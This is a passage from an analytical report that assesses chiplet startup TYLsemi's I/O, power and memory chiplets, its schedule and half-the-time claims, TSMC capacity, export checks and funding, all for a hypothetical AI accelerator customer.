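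The corrected figure is still competitive. Nvidia lists NVLink's bandwidth, counting both directions, as 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU for Blackwell and 3.6 for its successor, Vera Rubin. Counted the same way, TYLsemi's chiplet would also reach 3.6, so one per accelerator would match Vera Rubin. But our customer's chip wouldn't go on sale until 2029 or 2030. NVLink's bandwidth doubled from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, and if it keeps growing, the customer's chip might need two chiplets to keep up, which would take up more of the compute die's crowded edge.

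TYLsemi could license the SerDes instead of designing it. In a statement published by the UALink Consortium, Priyank Shukla of Synopsys described his company's 224G circuits as "proven". Licensing would reduce the technical risk, but competitors can license the same circuits, so TYLsemi would have to stand out in some other way.

### The optical part

At 200 gigabits per second per lane, an electrical signal fades after a metre or two of copper cable, which is long enough to connect the accelerators in one rack. For longer distances, the system has to convert the signal to light and send it through optical fibre. The conversion usually happens in a plug-in module at the edge of the server, so the electrical signal first has to cross the circuit board. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion into the processor's package or right next to it.

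This takes two kinds of die. A photonic die guides the light and switches it on and off, or makes it brighter and dimmer, to represent data. An electronic die, the EIC in TYL.IO EIC, drives the photonic die and amplifies the faint signals that come back. TYLsemi has announced plans only for the electronic die, so our customer would also need a photonic die, lasers and a way to attach the fibres.

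Co-packaged optics would save our customer only a little power. Assuming the scale-up link uses 5 picojoules per bit, it draws 72 watts at full speed. Halving that would save 36 watts, or about 1% of the power of a 3,000-watt accelerator. Optics' longer reach would be more useful, because it would let our customer join several racks into one machine.

### Why low voltage wastes power

Processors run at low voltage because the energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage. But power is voltage times current, so a lower voltage needs a higher current to deliver the same number of watts. The current then heats the wiring on its way to the processor:

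power lost in the wiring = current² × resistance

Doubling the current quadruples the loss. Processor cores typically run at 0.45 to 0.90 volts and get their power from 5 to 15 converters on the circuit board, each supplying 25 to 150 amps, according to Electronic Design's *Stackable POL Converter Module Powers Processors from Below*. Fifteen of the largest converters would provide 2,250 amps, but a 3,000-watt accelerator taking all its power at 0.75 volts would need 4,000 amps.

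TYL.Power is an integrated voltage regulator (IVR), which does the last voltage conversion inside the package, so power can travel most of the way at a higher voltage and lower current. The table compares the losses for a processor that needs 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts, with 0.1 milliohms of resistance in the wiring. It assumes the regulator sits at the end of that wiring.

| | Converter on the board | IVR, 90% efficient | IVR, 85% efficient |
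| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage in the wiring | 0.75 V | 1.8 V | 1.8 V |
| Current | 1,333 A | 617 A | 654 A |
| Lost in the wiring | 178 W | 38 W | 43 W |
| Lost in the IVR | none | 111 W | 176 W |
| Total lost | 178 W | 149 W | 219 W |

Compared with a design without one, an IVR saves 29 watts at 90% efficiency but wastes 41 watts more at 85%. The break-even efficiency is about 88%.

Raising the input voltage further helps only a little. At 3.3 volts, the 90% version loses 122 watts in total, and no input voltage can bring the loss below the 111 watts that the regulator itself wastes. The 85% version still loses more than the board converter.

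IVRs become more useful as processors use more power. At 3,000 watts, the same wiring would lose 1,600 watts without an IVR. With a 90% efficient IVR, the wiring would lose 343 watts and the IVR another 333. The break-even efficiency falls to about 73%. No one would build a system with a 1,600-watt wiring loss, but adding enough copper to avoid it gets harder as the current rises. Intel (2026) gives a similar reason for moving regulators into the package. They allow a higher input voltage, which eases the problem of getting so much current through a small area.

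All these figures leave out the converter on the board, which both designs need. That converter may waste less power when it supplies 1.8 volts instead of 0.75, which would favour the IVR.

### What an in-package regulator has to do

A typical voltage regulator switches its input on and off millions of times a second. To turn 1.8 volts into 0.75, it leaves the input on about 42% of the time. An inductor and some capacitors, called passives, smooth the pulses into a steady voltage. These parts take up a lot of room on a circuit board. TYLsemi plans to embed them in its chiplet.

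The processor also needs capacitors because its demand for current changes suddenly. When a matrix engine starts work, its current can jump before the regulator responds, and the voltage dips. Capacitors near the chip hold a local reserve of charge, as Electronic Design's *Startup Puts Passives in the Package for AI Power Delivery* (2025) explains. Designers also set the voltage a little higher than the processor needs, so it keeps working during a dip.

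A regulator inside the package can respond faster, which lets designers reduce this margin. That could save more power than the wiring does. If our customer could run its 1,000-watt processor at 0.72 volts instead of 0.75, the processor would use 922 watts, about 8% less. This assumes that all of its power goes into switching transistors, which overstates the saving somewhat. Even with the 85% efficient IVR, the total including losses would be about 1,120 watts, compared with 1,178 for the board converter at the original voltage. A regulator that looks too inefficient in the table could still be worth using.

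Tom's Hardware reported that TYL.Power will use closed-loop control and "die telemetry", meaning that the regulator adjusts to readings from sensors on the compute die. Our customer would have to include suitable sensors in its compute die before tape-out. If the customer later wanted another company's regulator, that regulator would need to be able to use the same readings.

The chiplet's 16nm process is several generations old, which is an advantage here because its transistors can handle higher voltages.

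An IVR also changes where heat is released. Some of the 178 watts in the first column of the table heats the circuit board, away from the processor. A 90% efficient IVR wastes 111 watts, all of it inside the package, where the cooling system is already removing 1,000 watts.

The regulators also need space. Assuming they can supply 5 amps per square millimetre, 4,000 amps would take 800 mm² of silicon. That is more than the area of our customer's compute die, and the memory and I/O chiplets already fill the die's edges, so the regulators would probably have to go underneath it. Our customer can't work out whether TYL.Power would help without knowing its efficiency, input voltage and maximum current, and TYLsemi's press release and its interview with Tom's Hardware don't include any of them.

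### Measured results and rival regulators

Intel's Haswell processors, which went on sale in 2013, had integrated regulators on the processor die. The regulators took in about 1.8 volts, and Intel's engineers reported a peak efficiency of around 90%, so the better IVR in the example is realistic. But a regulator reaches its peak efficiency at a particular load and is less efficient above or below it, so our customer should ask for an efficiency curve that covers the loads its engine will produce.

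Intel later tested a design with inductors embedded in the package. It was up to 37.6% more efficient than a low-dropout regulator, according to eeNews Europe's *Fully integrated voltage regulator for 3D chiplet packages*. This figure is relative, and low-dropout regulators are a weak standard of comparison because they turn excess voltage into heat. One that converts 1.8 volts to 0.75 can be at most 42% efficient, so a 37.6% improvement would bring it to only 57%. The test also covered loads of up to 1 amp, compared with more than 1,300 amps in the example.

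The Component Club's *PowerLattice Develops Power Delivery Chiplet That Cuts Power by 50%* reports that the startup PowerLattice has raised $31 million and says its power-delivery chiplet can cut the total power needed for computing by more than 50%. The article includes no measurements and treats the technology as not yet validated.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. In the 1,000-watt example, a regulator and wiring with no losses would save only 178 of 1,178 watts, or 15%. To save half, the processor would also have to run at about 0.58 volts instead of 0.75 without slowing down. Even at an extreme 3,000 watts through the same wiring, eliminating every loss would save only 35%. PowerLattice may be comparing its chiplet with an unusually wasteful system, or counting other gains, such as processors that no longer have to slow down when power runs short.

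Empower, another startup, claims that its Crescendo regulators respond 20 times faster than board-level designs and are up to five times smaller and 20% more efficient, according to Electronic Design's *Integrated Voltage Regulators Help Pull Heat Out of Processors*. The efficiency claim also depends on which board-level design is used for comparison. If 20% is a relative improvement, that design must be less than 83% efficient, because otherwise Empower's regulator would produce more power than it took in.

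Intel is also promoting an IVR chiplet, which uses capacitors instead of inductors, to customers of its chip factories. Public research institutes are working on the problem too. In *Tyndall and CEA-Leti Reach Major Milestone in 3D Integrated Power Conversion*, Tyndall National Institute announced the tape-out of a control chip for a converter that stacks inductors on a layer of capacitors.

TYLsemi therefore has more direct competition in power chiplets than in PCIe chiplets. PowerLattice has raised almost three-quarters as much money for power chiplets alone as TYLsemi has for its whole range. TYLsemi's advantage would be selling a regulator it has already tested with its own I/O chiplets in a TSMC package.

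### What TYL.Mem could be

TYLsemi has said only that TYL.Mem will connect memory. Tom's Hardware assumes this means memory controllers and the circuits that send the signals. The two likely versions of the chiplet would do very different jobs for our customer.

One chiplet would sit between the compute die and the HBM stacks. Today, a designer usually builds the HBM interface into the compute die, which ties that die to one generation of memory. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, for example, so a die designed for one can't use the other. With the interface on a separate chiplet, the customer could change the chiplet and keep the compute die. The data would cross an extra link, though, which would add some delay and use some power.

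The other version would add ordinary memory over CXL. Marvell already sells CXL controllers that expand a server's memory and a 260-lane switch that lets the servers in a rack share a pool of it (Marvell, 2026). Gupta also mentioned memory expansion chiplets in the 2024 statement, so the founders have considered this market before.

CXL memory is cheaper than HBM but much slower. One HBM4 stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second, so six deliver about 12. The 32 lanes of TYLsemi's PCIe chiplet together carry about half a terabyte per second each way. To produce one word for one user, a language model typically reads all the weights it uses. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes, reading them takes about 8 milliseconds from six HBM4 stacks and about 195 milliseconds over CXL. Our customer could keep less urgent data in CXL memory, such as the stored context of conversations that are waiting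 for a user's reply, but would still need HBM for the weights.

### Getting the memory itself

Neither version would produce memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM in large volumes, and the biggest buyers reserve it far ahead. Micron had agreed prices and quantities for its entire 2026 HBM supply before the year began. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it already had customers for all its 2026 memory, including ordinary kinds. Switching to CXL therefore might not have avoided the shortage.

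With six stacks per chip, our customer needs 600,000, which is a large purchase for a startup but a small order for the memory makers. Suppose, very roughly, that Nvidia earns $50,000 for each GPU it sells, including networking, and that each GPU uses eight stacks. At its latest quarterly data-centre revenue of about $107.6 billion, Nvidia would use 600,000 stacks in a little over three days. A memory maker that is short of supply therefore has little reason to put our customer ahead of Nvidia.

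Memory also costs a lot compared with everything TYLsemi offers to save. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's B200 implies about $400 per stack. At that price, our customer's memory would cost $240 million, while the entire chiplet version in TYLsemi's illustration costs $150 million. A 10% rise in memory prices would add $24 million.

TYLsemi says TYL.Forge covers foundry, packaging and production, but its announcement doesn't mention buying memory. TYLsemi could help by combining several customers' orders, although they would all need the same type of HBM at about the same time. Otherwise, our customer has to negotiate with the memory makers itself, and should do so before its engineers fix the layout of the compute die, because until TYL.Mem exists, that layout determines which generation of HBM the chip can use.

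## From design to production, and the claim of half the time

Our customer now has an engine in RTL, a list of chiplets and, if the negotiations succeeded, a memory supplier. TYL.Forge is meant to turn these into 100,000 packaged chips. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *TYLsemi raises 43 million*, TYLsemi is "now engaging lead customers" for TYL.Forge, so any figure for its speed is still a forecast.

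### Three places to start

If a company brings TYL.Forge only a concept, TYLsemi helps develop the design and then implements it. If the company brings RTL, TYLsemi starts with the physical layout. A company with a finished die needs TYLsemi only to package the die with chiplets, test it and manage production.

Alphawave, the founders' former employer, offered even more starting points. TSMC's partner page for the company lists five, including a netlist (RTL translated into a list of logic gates and the connections between them) and a completed layout.

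Our customer has RTL for only the matrix engine, so it would start somewhere between a concept and finished RTL. The compute die also needs an interface to the HBM, wiring to move data between the engine's blocks, a small control processor and UCIe circuits. Someone has to design or license these parts and check that they work with the engine. Gupta's fastest schedule is for a customer that already has "mature final RTL or a netlist".

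### Who does the work, and who pays for mistakes

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that smaller companies need a partner that takes responsibility for "the entire implementation and supply chain". That describes who manages the work, but the contract determines who pays when something fails. The last column below shows a plausible division of the losses, though TYLsemi's terms may differ.

| Step | Who does it | Gupta's estimate | Who might bear a loss |
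| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture and RTL | customer, with help from TYLsemi | 3 to 6 months | customer |
| Physical design and tape-out | TYLsemi | 6 to 9 months | customer for faulty RTL, TYLsemi for a faulty layout |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 4 to 5 months | whoever bought the wafers |
| Assembly, testing and qualification | packaging and test companies, managed by TYLsemi | about 2 months | whoever owns the dies |
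| Volume production | the same companies | none given | depends on whether the customer pays per wafer or per working chip |

In physical design, software converts the RTL into gates, and engineers decide where the large blocks go. The software then places the gates and draws the wires. After that, the team checks that every signal arrives on time, that no part of the die runs short of power, and that the layout obeys TSMC's manufacturing rules. If a check fails, the team often has to move something and repeat the other checks. If the fix requires a change to the RTL, the work goes back to the customer. Gupta's company cites these feedback loops as its reason for promising to cut the time by only 50%.

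Responsibility would be hardest to settle for faults where the two companies' work meets. Suppose the engine draws a sudden surge of current that the layout can't supply. Our customer could blame the layout, and TYLsemi could reply that nobody had told it about the surge. A good contract would define the engine's expected behaviour before layout begins and include test programs for TYLsemi to check it.

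After tape-out, TSMC makes the masks and starts processing the wafers. Foundries usually charge for wafers that meet agreed electrical limits, regardless of how many dies on them work, so the buyer bears the ordinary cost of defects. Testers then probe each die, and the packaging company assembles those that pass.

Qualification checks that the finished product will last. One common test runs sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Gupta allows "perhaps another two months" for assembly, testing and qualification together. If our customer wanted the full test before accepting the chip, that would leave only two or three weeks for everything else.

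### Adding up the schedule

Gupta's estimates add up to 12 months (6 + 4 + 2) to 16 months (9 + 5 + 2) from a mature design. Starting from a concept adds three to six months, for a total of 15 to 22, though some of that work can overlap with the layout. Gupta expects the early phase of a first-generation product to take around six months, so 18 to 22 months is a reasonable estimate for our customer.

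One sentence in Tom's Hardware gives a much faster schedule by including fabrication, assembly, testing and qualification in the six to nine months to tape-out. That can't be right, because fabrication begins after tape-out, and Gupta, as quoted, adds those steps separately.

The table compares these totals with the two or three years, sometimes more, that custom chips take now.

| Starting point | TYLsemi's schedule | Saving against 2 years | Saving against 3 years |
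| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature design | 12 to 16 months | 33% to 50% | 56% to 67% |
| Concept, no overlap | 15 to 22 months | 8% to 38% | 39% to 58% |
| Our customer | 18 to 22 months | 8% to 25% | 39% to 50% |

TYLsemi halves a two-year timeline only in its best case. It halves a three-year timeline for every customer with a mature design, and our customer would just manage that if nothing went wrong. But if those two or three years include the architecture work, comparing them with a schedule that starts from a mature design is unfair. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) puts the usual gap between designing a chip and producing it at "often two years", which favours the two-year baseline.

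Reusing chiplets also can't shorten manufacturing. Fabrication, assembly and testing take six or seven months on Gupta's figures, about as long as for a conventional chip. In a two-year project, that leaves 17 or 18 months for design. To finish in 12 months, TYLsemi would have to do the design in five or six, a cut of about 70%, even though the compute die is new. Halving only the time to tape-out is much more plausible. That would take about nine months, the slow end of Gupta's range. TYLsemi's promise refers to "development time", which could mean the whole project or only the time to tape-out.

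Gupta's schedule also ends at "production samples", before the factory has made chips in volume. If our customer started in January 2027, it would have samples between July and November 2028. This fits TYLsemi's hope that its customers' processors will reach the market in 2029 or 2030.

The chiplets have to be ready too. On the same schedule, our customer's compute die would tape out between January and April 2028. Samples of the PCIe chiplet are due in the second half of 2027, which would give TYLsemi just enough time to test it before the tape-out. The scale-up chiplet comes later and has no date. If our customer needs it to connect a rack of accelerators, that chiplet could determine the schedule, however quickly TYLsemi lays out the compute die.

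### If the first tape-out fails

Tests on the first chips may reveal a fault that software can't work around. Suppose engineers need one to three months to find and correct it. Fabricating, assembling and testing the new version then takes another six to seven months. A failed first tape-out would add seven to ten months in total, and our customer's 18 to 22 months would become 25 to 32.

The delay can be shorter if only the wiring is faulty. Factories build the transistors first and the wires on top, so a cautious customer asks the factory to hold back some wafers before the wiring stage. The factory can then finish those wafers with new masks for the wiring alone. A full set of masks at 3nm probably costs tens of millions of dollars, which TYLsemi would find difficult to pay from the $43 million it has raised.

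Proven chiplets should make a second tape-out less likely. Suppose the compute circuits have a 40% chance of a serious fault and newly designed I/O circuits have a 20% chance (both figures are invented). A single die with both would have a 52% chance of needing a second tape-out, compared with 40% for a new compute die used with proven I/O chiplets. If each failure adds an average of eight and a half months, the chiplets would reduce the expected delay by about one month. They would also limit the work, because a fault in the compute die wouldn't require new masks for the I/O. But our customer would be one of the first to use TYLsemi's chiplets and might be the one to discover their faults.

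Some conventional projects that take three years presumably include a second tape-out. Comparing them with a TYLsemi project that needs only one tape-out makes the time saving look larger than it is.

### Meta's four chips

Gupta also uses Meta's four chips as an example of faster development, telling SiliconANGLE that they took "just two years" and that a monolithic approach would have taken at least four years. The chips are the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) 300, 400, 450 and 500.

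The MTIA family does reuse a lot. The MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of HBM, and the MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets. The MTIA 450 doubles the memory bandwidth and adds number formats that suit inference (running a trained model). The MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets and a separate one for PCIe. Meta wrote that it can upgrade each chiplet separately and make improvements "in months rather than years". The last three generations also share a chassis, rack and network, so some of the time is saved when technicians install the finished chips.

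Meta was reusing parts that it had designed for its own needs. Each network chiplet in the MTIA 300 contains six custom network interfaces (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026, *MTIA 300*). Sixteen communication engines outside the main grid of arithmetic circuits pass requests directly to those interfaces. As a result, exchanging data with other accelerators slows large matrix multiplications by less than 0.5%. Meta achieved this by designing the chip and its communication software together. Our customer could build similar engines into its compute die, but it would have to fit them to what TYLsemi's standard chiplet offered.

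Meta says it can release a chip every six months or less, compared with every one to two years for the industry. Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, said the company was building them in parallel, The Spokesman-Review reported. A company that starts a two-year project every six months will eventually release a chip every six months, though each chip still takes two years. Our customer wants only one chip, so it needs a shorter project.

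Gupta also described the four chips as finished when most of them weren't:

| Chip | Latest reported status |
| --- | --- |
| MTIA 300 | in production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | lab testing complete; manufacturing planned from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | first 12 samples received on 1 September 2026; deployment planned for the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | design due to be finished around October 2026; deployment planned for the end of 2027 |

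The plan for the MTIA 400 comes from an internal memo seen by Paul, Cherney and Nellis of Reuters. According to the memo, testing the chip took six weeks and found no major problems. *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the MTIA 450's performance was within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations. But Song expected several more months of debugging and optimisation while TSMC increased output, according to 杨 in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*.

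The family will probably take longer than two years to reach data centres. Taipei Times (2025) carried a report that Meta had begun a small deployment of a new training chip in March 2025 and would increase production if the test went well. That chip was probably the MTIA 300. If so, the last chip in the family will be deployed almost three years after the first one's trial.

Going by Meta's dates, the MTIA 500 should take about 14 months to get from a finished design to data centres, whereas Gupta allows six or seven months from tape-out to samples. If our customer needed 12 to 15 months to reach tape-out and then took as long as Meta, its chips would be in use after 26 to 29 months. That is less than three years, but much more than half that time.

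The family supports the argument for reusing chiplets, but it is poor evidence for hiring a small supplier, because Meta developed it with Broadcom. It is also poor evidence for open standards. In its account, Meta refers to open standards for racks and software but doesn't name one for the links between dies.

Meta can also survive failures that would ruin our customer. Paul and colleagues wrote that its chip effort had "floundered" since it began more than five years ago. Meta has cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and inference planned for 2028 or 2029. According to 杨, Song told reporters that at Meta's scale it would be unacceptable for a chip to cost about 30% more because it did both jobs.

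### Losses in assembly

Suppose each of the five dies in TYLsemi's illustration has a 99% chance of being good after testing, and assembly succeeds 98% of the time. The share of good packages is:

0.99⁵ × 0.98 = 93%

Our customer would have to assemble about 107,000 packages to get 100,000 good ones. Its accelerator also needs six stacks of HBM. If each stack has the same 99% chance of being good, the share of good packages falls to 88%, and the customer would have to assemble about 114,000.

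By the earlier estimates, a package contains about $580 of logic silicon, a $505 interposer and $2,400 of memory. Scrapping 14,000 of them would cost about $49 million, which is more than TYLsemi has raised. A small improvement, to a 99.8% chance of each part being good and a 99% chance of assembly succeeding, would cut the loss to about $11 million.

Most of this loss would occur without chiplets, because the single-die version has almost the same risk of a hidden defect and needs the same memory. The packaging company can reduce the loss by testing the logic dies on the interposer before attaching the memory, if its process allows that.

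Packaging companies usually limit their liability to roughly the price of their own work, which is much less than the value of the parts they handle. If our customer pays TYLsemi a fixed price per working chip, TYLsemi has to absorb the rest of any loss. The customer is then protected only if TYLsemi can cover that loss, and a $49 million loss could bankrupt it. It would be safer to agree on a minimum yield, share the losses if yield falls below it, and start with a small batch.

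### Getting wafers and packaging from TSMC

TYL.Forge will initially use only TSMC's technology and partners. TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity was in short supply in September, and Nvidia and Apple had the largest shares, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. In October, TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after it checked whether its customers would have enough money and electricity. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as reported by 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

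At the defect rate used earlier, our customer needs about 1,700 wafers of compute dies and 800 of I/O chiplets to assemble 114,000 packages. It also needs about 4,800 wafers of interposers. Each interposer has to hold all the dies and memory, so only about 24 fit on a wafer. Packaging could therefore be harder to get than silicon.

At the earlier prices, all these wafers would cost about $124 million. *台积电法说会*, by 张, puts TSMC's third-quarter revenue at $46.7 billion, so TSMC takes in $124 million about every six hours. It could easily fit in the order, but would lose very little by postponing it. TSMC plans capacity with customers years ahead, so TYLsemi would have to commit to volumes well before our customer's design was finished. TYLsemi hasn't announced any reserved production capacity.

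张 reported that TSMC plans to start 3nm production at a new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter. Another factory in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. Our customer would need most of its wafers in late 2028 or 2029, when all four should be running. Whether there will be enough capacity depends on how much Nvidia and the other large buyers want by then.

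Packaging may also get more expensive. TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to supply-chain reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC hasn't confirmed it. A 20% increase would add about $100 to the price of each of our customer's interposers, or more than $10 million in total. It would add about $85 per interposer for the single-die version, so it would barely affect the choice between the two designs.

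A packaging shortage could easily cancel out the time TYLsemi saves. If a customer finished its design three months early but then waited an extra three months for packaging, it would get its chips no sooner.

### Packaging by Intel, ASE or Amkor

TYLsemi may later use other packaging suppliers, and Gupta named Intel, ASE and Amkor. ASE and Amkor are OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), which assemble and test chips made in other companies' factories. TSMC's own OSAT partners are expanding to relieve the CoWoS shortage, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

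Intel's alternative, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges in the package base where two dies meet, so the package doesn't need one large interposer under all the dies. This could help our customer, whose interposers take up many wafers. Intel's Foveros technology stacks dies on top of each other or on a shared base.

Our customer couldn't switch from CoWoS to any of these in an emergency. The package determines where the bumps on the compute die go and how the links between dies behave, so a late change could mean a new layout and another tape-out. If our customer wants a second option, TYLsemi has to plan for it during physical design, and its chiplets have to suit both packages. Even then, the compute dies would come from TSMC.

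Amkor's planned capacity in Arizona might also eventually let our customer get both its logic dies and its packaging in the United States, with TSMC making 3nm wafers in the same state. The memory would probably still come from Asia.

### Export checks on new chip designs

TSMC also has to know whose chip it is making. In 2024, researchers found TSMC-made dies in a Huawei AI accelerator, although US rules bar Huawei from buying them. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring foundries to check the designers of advanced chips more carefully.

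The rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16nm or below is a restricted data-centre processor unless the foundry shows otherwise. It can do so if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors and an acceptable company does the packaging. It can also rely on a statement about the chip's performance from a designer that the US government has approved or authorised. If neither applies, the foundry may need a US export licence to deliver the chip.

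Our customer's chip would be too large for the transistor exemption. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 mm² of silicon, made on an older node than 3nm. At the same density, a 500 mm² compute die would have about 65 billion. So the customer would need to qualify as a designer, or get a licence if its chip exceeded the performance limits and was going somewhere that required one.

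As published, the rule temporarily authorised designers based in Taiwan and many countries friendly to the US until 13 April 2026. After that, a designer had to apply for approval and could count as authorised for 180 days while it waited. The original list of approved designers included Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek but not TYLsemi, so a customer that hired one of those three might face fewer questions.

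The Commerce Department has changed its AI chip policy several times since then, for example by dropping a broader export rule in May 2025. Before booking wafers, our customer should check whether the April 2026 deadline and the 180-day period still apply. It should also agree with TSMC on which company counts as the designer, since our customer writes the RTL but TYLsemi produces the layout and manages the order. TSMC may want to vet both companies, their owners and the chip's intended users. They can do most of this during physical design, but if they leave it until tape-out, the finished layout might have to wait for approval.

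## Checking whether the company can deliver

If our customer signs with TYLsemi, it will probably pay for a year and a half of work before it gets a sample of its chip. Before signing, it needs to know what TYLsemi has already built and whether the company can afford to finish the rest.

### What the launch announcement promised

In July 2026 TYLsemi called its chiplets "production-ready". Chipmakers normally use the term for a part that has passed qualification and that a factory can make in volume, but TYLsemi's first samples are due in 2027. TYLsemi also applied the term to a portfolio that included memory, although it described TYL.Mem as "planned" in the same release. At best, the term may mean that customers can start designing around the chiplets' specifications. That would help our customer, whose engineers need to know where the bumps go and how much power each chiplet draws, but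 specifications can change until tape-out, and sometimes after it.

The term "pre-validated" has a similar problem. Chip engineers usually call checking a design in simulation "verification" and testing the manufactured chip "validation". TYLsemi may have verified its designs, but it can't have validated a chiplet that no factory has made. Gupta told SiliconANGLE that customers could build on "pre-validated" chiplets, perhaps meaning that the chiplets contain licensed circuits that already work in other companies' chips. That would lower the risk, though the combination would still be new.

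TYLsemi also said that its "Tier-1 customer engagements validate technology readiness and market opportunity". Interest from large companies is some evidence of a market opportunity, but much weaker evidence that the technology is ready, because those companies haven't had a chiplet to test. By comparison, Reuters' *Tsavorite secures over $100 million in pre-orders for AI chips* (2025) reports that the AI chip startup Tsavorite announced more than $100 million of pre-orders. That figure is more informative than "engagements", although buyers can sometimes cancel pre-orders.

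### What "in partnership with TSMC" could mean

TYLsemi says it will provide samples "in partnership with TSMC", but any company that pays TSMC to make its chips could say this. TSMC also has formal partner programmes. Members of one, the Value Chain Alliance, take other companies' designs to production, which is the kind of work TYL.Forge would do. In September 2026, TSMC listed seven members of this alliance, including Alchip, GUC and imec, but not TYLsemi. The July membership list of the 3DFabric Alliance, TSMC's programme for advanced packaging, included Alphawave but not TYLsemi.

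TYLsemi's release has no statement from TSMC. By contrast, a TSMC director publicly welcomed imec's design-service business when it joined the 3DFabric Alliance, as Digital Engineering 24/7 reported. TYLsemi is most likely an ordinary foundry customer, which is enough to get chips made, and such a young company is unlikely to have joined these programmes already. But our customer shouldn't assume that TSMC has vetted TYLsemi's work or reserved any capacity for it.

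Membership wouldn't make TSMC responsible for TYLsemi's promises either, as TSMC says it is "not responsible for commitments made to customers by ecosystem partners". But TSMC's assessment programme, TSMC9000, could help our customer. TSMC reviews a licensed circuit design before its supplier makes a test chip, then reviews measurements from the chip. These include results from split lots, wafers that the factory deliberately makes at the edges of its normal variation. TSMC's customers can look up each circuit's scores, known faults and production record online. Our customer should ask TYLsemi which circuits in the PCIe chiplet have scores based on chip measurements.

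TSMC may also have a small financial interest in TYLsemi. Hu and Lee, citing unnamed sources in *Kleiner Perkins partner Wen Hsieh to launch TSMC-backed new fund*, reported that Hsieh left the venture capital firm to start a fund backed by TSMC. Nikkei later named TSMC among the investors in the $300 million fund run by Hsieh's firm, Matter Venture Partners, which led TYLsemi's funding round. If Matter used that fund to invest in TYLsemi, TSMC indirectly owns a little of the startup. This might help the founders get a meeting with TSMC, but investors in a venture fund don't usually choose which companies it backs.

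### How much of the team was in place

TYLsemi's job advertisements suggest that it was still making basic design decisions shortly before the launch. In June 2026 it was advertising for a *High-Performance IO Architect* to define the high-speed I/O design for all its product families. The architect would guide the choice of SerDes, including whether to license it, decide how the chiplets use UCIe, and discuss the product definition with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The advertisement mentions a head of engineering and existing digital and analog teams, so some of this work may already have been under way.

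Other important jobs were open too. embedded.jobs' *TylSemi* listed vacancies for a PCIe design lead, a firmware architect and an analog engineer to work on voltage regulators. It showed 15 new advertisements in June and put the company's size at 11 to 50 people. In July another job board's page, Startup Jobs' *TYLsemi*, showed 41 openings. If both boards were roughly right, TYLsemi was trying to at least nearly double its staff.

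TYLsemi was still hiring in September. It advertised for a *Package Design Engineer* to design packages from the bump layout to tape-out, and for a *Lead of IP, EDA and SoC ecosystem* to manage all customer projects at a company "in its earliest and most consequential stage". Job advertisements are imperfect evidence, since companies may leave them online after filling a post or advertise for a second person to do the same work. Still, these suggest that TYLsemi did not yet have a finished product.

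They also raise doubts about the 2027 date. Gupta allows six or seven months from tape-out to samples, so the PCIe chiplet has to tape out between December 2026 and June 2027 for samples to arrive in the second half of 2027. If the I/O architect started in July 2026 and the early design phase took six months, as Gupta expects for a first-generation product, the design would be mature in January 2027 and tape out between July and October. Samples would then arrive between January and May 2028. TYLsemi can meet its date if the design was well advanced before the architect arrived, or if it can overlap the early design phase with the one that follows.

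Our customer's own compute die is due to tape out between January and April 2028. After a delay of even a few months, the customer might have to commit to a layout before anyone had tested the chiplet that will sit beside the die.

### What $43 million has to pay for

TYLsemi needs to design a 3nm PCIe chiplet and a 16nm power chiplet, then a larger scale-up chiplet. It also has to pay for at least one set of masks for each. Foundries generally keep mask prices confidential, and TYLsemi hasn't published a budget, so the costs below are assumptions. They cover the 18 months from the launch to the end of 2027.

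A company can get its first chips by buying its own masks or by joining a shared run, in which the foundry puts several companies' designs on one set of masks and divides the cost. A shared run produces only a small number of chips, so TYLsemi would still need its own masks before volume production.

| Cost | Shared runs | Own masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 staff at an average of $225,000 a year | $20 million | $20 million |
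| Design software and computing | $6 million | $6 million |
| Licences for SerDes, PCIe and UCIe circuits | $8 million | $8 million |
| Masks for the 3nm PCIe chiplet | $3 million | $20 million |
| Masks for the 16nm power chiplet | $1 million | $4 million |
| Wafers, packaging and testing | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | $41 million | $61 million |

On these assumptions, TYLsemi can barely afford samples from shared runs and would be $18 million short if it bought its own masks. If masks cost half as much and the team had only 40 people, the cost with its own masks would fall to about $43 million. But one serious fault in the 3nm chiplet could mean paying for much of its mask set again.

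Eliyan raised a similar amount, $40 million, and had working silicon on TSMC's 5nm process less than a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Eliyan’s chiplet interconnect technology reaches key manufacturing milestone* (2023). But Eliyan was building a link circuit, which is a much smaller job than a complete 32-lane PCIe chiplet, and TYLsemi is also designing a power chiplet.

The scale-up chiplet would add another set of 3nm masks, at $20 million, and perhaps $5 million in licences. Keeping the same team and software for 2028 would cost a further $17.5 million. These costs add up to about as much as the whole July round and would bring the total to roughly $104 million by the end of 2028.

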